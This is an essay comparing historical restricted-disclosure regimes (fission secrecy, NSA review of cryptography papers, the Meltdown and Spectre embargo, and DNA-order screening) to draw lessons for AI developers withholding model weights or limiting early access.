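The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about atomic explosions years before anyone knew how to cause one. In 1935, he proposed that scientists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries, as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. British physicists showed little enthusiasm. After German scientists split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, but Fermi dismissed the request.

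A bomb seemed possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was investigating this. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons. The letter itself was more tentative. Szilard wrote that a cable might follow. When none came for weeks, the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

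Fermi's group had found the same thing and sent its papers to a journal, but agreed to delay publication. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider agreement. Scientists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promised support and Niels Bohr of Denmark went along, but Joliot refused.

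Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed the French refusal to join the secrecy pact to one published letter. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and the French doubted that every laboratory would obey a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University. They thought they might lose funding for nuclear power if someone else published first. They also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and had just read a news release that wrongly credited their discovery to Americans.

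On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. The paper may also have encouraged Soviet research.

The second attempt succeeded. In June 1940, as German troops defeated France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee would show sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, it controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, without help from the government. The plan worked because the war had changed many minds and because it needed the consent of a few editors instead of every laboratory. Nearly all important American physics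 papers went through one journal.

The most valuable secret was probably Fermi's finding, made with a student, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. Later that year, German scientists did their own experiments and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. The Germans could replace Fermi's paper by measuring carbon themselves, and the secrecy worked because they got the wrong answer.

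The secrecy also misled people on Fermi's own side. French scientists who had escaped to England were committed to deuterium too, and the British followed them. Breit's committee also could not stop papers that nobody recognised as dangerous. On 15 June, an American journal printed an account of the first step towards making plutonium, because the scientists who wrote it had not connected their work with fission.

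Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped make about fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet project. Soviet spies had already sent reports from Britain, so it is hard to say how much difference his letter made.

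People threatened by Nazi Germany gained if the secrecy slowed German work on a bomb. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy protected one side's lead and did not prevent a bomb from being built. One of the withheld papers predicted that plutonium could fuel a chain reaction, and a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki, whose residents were also outside the agreement.

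A company that withholds an AI model loses sales, and its customers go without a product they could use immediately. The physicists mainly gave up recognition, and Szilard suggested paying young researchers who were not yet established. Only a few laboratories could have repeated the carbon measurement, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights once they are published.

### Sending papers to the code-breakers

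In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned a professional society for engineers that its next conference might break arms-export law because some of the papers were about cryptography. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own. The US Patent Office then ordered two groups of inventors to keep their encryption devices secret, but withdrew the orders in 1978 after protests, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

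The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law restricting research, but an internal NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival", as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports. Inman then asked for talks with researchers. In 1980, the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of its members had asked for clearance to see classified information.

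The group proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. George Davida, one of the inventors who had received a secrecy order, was the only member to dissent. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

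The NSA objected to few papers. The table combines Wallerstein's figures with those in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988) and Markoff's *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (1989).

| Up to | Papers submitted | What the NSA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 35 to 46 | Raised concerns about two |
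| 1984 | About 200 | Challenged nine; authors changed six and withdrew three |
| 1988 | More than 500 | Asked for changes in "a small number"; at least one researcher did not publish |
| 1989 | Not reported | Said it approved about 93% |

By the 1984 figures, the agency challenged 4.5% of papers and authors withdrew 1.5%. Yet Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the system a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored". That is hard to believe, because the field published fewer than 100 papers a year by Wallerstein's count. Pierce took the phrase from a book published in 1982, when submissions were still few, so the claim may have been true at first.

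An author who cooperated could not guarantee that a paper would stay secret. In 1989, Xerox held back a paper by one of its scientists, Ralph Merkle, on cheap and fast encryption. Xerox officials said the NSA had asked it to, though the agency said it had no record of reviewing the paper. A colleague whom Merkle had asked for comments gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites. Markoff reported that Merkle disagreed with Gilmore's decision, but by then nobody could withdraw the copies.

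Accounts differ on whether the system ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) stated that the system was still in effect and had apparently done no lasting damage to research. Both could be true if the NSA still accepted papers after most authors had stopped sending them.

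Outsiders seem to have lost little from the review, because nearly all the papers were published. They may not have gained much either. Inman recalled that foreign governments adopted the new methods more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA could still read more of their messages than it had expected. He also told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the choice again, he would care more about how quickly researchers could produce systems to protect companies and the government.

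The NSA probably affected the public more through technical standards. In the 1970s, it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the secret key in an encryption method that many banks came to use. IBM's design used 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56 without giving bank customers a say. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made it 256 times easier to break the encryption by trying every possible key.

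The NSA wanted to read foreign messages, but it did not sell encryption in competition with the authors whose papers it reviewed. A coalition of AI developers that reviewed other developers' models would be judging its competitors. Wallerstein also warned that cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers and one government agency that understood their work. AI has far more researchers, and a reviewer would have to predict what millions of customers might do with a model.

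### A secret shared with the biggest customers

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. In 2017, researchers at Google and elsewhere discovered that this leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read another program's secrets. They called the flaws Meltdown and Spectre. The danger was especially serious for cloud companies, whose customers often share the same computers.

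Google's security team, Project Zero, set an embargo after consulting the affected companies, according to SecurityWeek. The team usually gives companies 90 days to release fixes but allowed much longer this time. The embargo lasted about six months and ended on 3 January 2018, six days early, partly because outsiders had noticed strange changes to Linux, a widely used operating system. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, had accepted these changes even though they slowed computers down, which he normally didn't allow.

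| Organisation | Notice before the news broke |
|---|---|
| Cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Months |
| Some Linux developers | About two months |
| FreeBSD, a volunteer-led operating system | About 11 days |
| DragonFly BSD, a smaller one | None |
| Smaller cloud companies, including DigitalOcean, Linode and OVH | None |
| US-CERT and CERT/CC, which coordinate responses to security flaws | None |

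DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports how much notice cloud companies had. Digital Journal reported that the largest providers had at least 60 days. IBM was the only company that reported contacting the US government before the news broke, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). Intel, which made many of the affected processors, reportedly warned some customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government (Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018)).

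*The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports on a conference discussion among several of the people affected, three weeks after the disclosure. Katie McLaughlin worked for Divio, a small cloud company that had received no warning. Divio kept its customers' websites online but stopped anyone from changing them, and its service had still not fully recovered by the time of the conference. McLaughlin said that "no one died", but pointed out that other companies host more critical systems. Larger companies could build their own fixes, while many others had to wait for someone else's.

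Several smaller cloud companies that normally compete worked together on repairs once they learned of the Intel vulnerability. DragonFly's developers had fixes within about 48 hours. Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, argued that the developers could have had those fixes almost six months earlier without the embargo. They may have worked quickly partly because they could study other people's fixes by then.

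But Kees Cook, a Google engineer who had known about the flaws in advance, made a good case for the embargo. He told the conference that an early leak in July would have left everyone exposed for months without a fix. He blamed the choice of whom to tell, not the secrecy. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, thought foreign intelligence services had probably learned of the flaws from the companies' own messages. If he was right, the embargo kept the secret from small defenders and ordinary criminals but not from the most capable attackers.

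Telling more organisations a secret makes a leak more likely, but less so if they are told late. Suppose each organisation that knows has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret in any month. If ten organisations know for six months, the chance of a leak is 26%. If 50 know for all six months, it is 78%. If ten know for all six months and the other 40 for the last month, it is 39%. Giving small defenders a month's warning would therefore add much less risk than including them from the start.

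Cook also said that work on repairs seemed to speed up once the main Linux developers knew about the flaws, so flaws may have to stay secret longer if the people who can fix them aren't told. Senator John Thune and Representative Greg Walden, who led two congressional committees, similarly wrote that failing to warn companies that need time for testing can "significantly increase the risks", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

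The exclusion also gave the largest cloud companies an advantage over smaller rivals, whether or not anyone intended it. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer, did not suspect malice. At the conference, Jonathan Corbet, the editor of a Linux news site, worried that only the largest providers would get such warnings in the future.

This case resembles a defender-first window more than a decision to keep weights private. The companies withheld information about a defect rather than a product anyone wanted to buy, and they had a date for revealing it. Restricting an AI model also denies people its legitimate uses, and the restriction may have no end date. In both cases, though, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the insiders, with early warning of the defect in 2017 and early access to Mythos Preview in 2026.

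### Companies that screen orders for DNA

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence, and someone could use this service to get parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009, a group of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check orders against databases of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity to make genes.

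The other companies may screen orders too, but they have not promised to. Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. If one company refuses a customer, the customer can try another, so the members' 80% share does not mean they would stop 80% of dangerous orders.

Tests have found weaknesses in the screening. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and receiving them from 36. Turning such pieces into a working virus still takes considerable skill. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

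Governments have started to make the companies' screening of DNA orders a requirement. In 2024, the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. That rule would not have applied to privately funded buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union.

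The public benefits when screening stops a dangerous order, but nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented. Legitimate researchers who work on dangerous organisms may face questions and delays, while most other customers barely notice. Because a supplier examines each order separately and can refuse the next one, screening is more like an AI provider blocking dangerous requests on its own servers than like a developer withholding a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot screen requests from people who run the model themselves.

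### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Inside | Withheld | Outsiders' substitutes | Who gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | Research results | Their own experiments, which misled the Germans | Germany's enemies probably gained; British reactor research may have lost |
| Cryptography review | The NSA and willing authors | A few papers, or parts of them | Work by authors who did not take part; leaked copies | Little sign of a large gain or loss |
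| Processor flaws | Google, chip makers and large customers | Details of two flaws | Independent discovery; clues in Linux | Customers of large clouds gained; small clouds and their customers lost time |
| DNA screening | Most large suppliers | Dangerous orders | Non-members; disguised orders | The public gains if screening stops an attack; some researchers face delays |

In two of the cases, participation depended partly on people's contacts, so some who mattered were left out. Weart thinks the French might have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. In 2017, volunteer projects like DragonFly were at a disadvantage because they did not buy processors from Intel. An AI coalition that chose early users from its members' largest customers could also leave out people who matter.

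Two of the secrets also left traces. Flyorov noticed missing papers, and outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, so a careful observer may realise that something is being hidden even if nobody leaks it. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted some risk of alerting such observers when they announced their cryptography findings, because they wanted other organisations to replace vulnerable systems.

The cryptography review and DNA screening left most papers and orders unrestricted, which helps explain why outsiders lost so little. An agreement not to publish any advanced model's weights would be much broader. The physicists' censorship in 1940 came closest to that, but a world war kept the physicists committed to it, and they had no paying customers.
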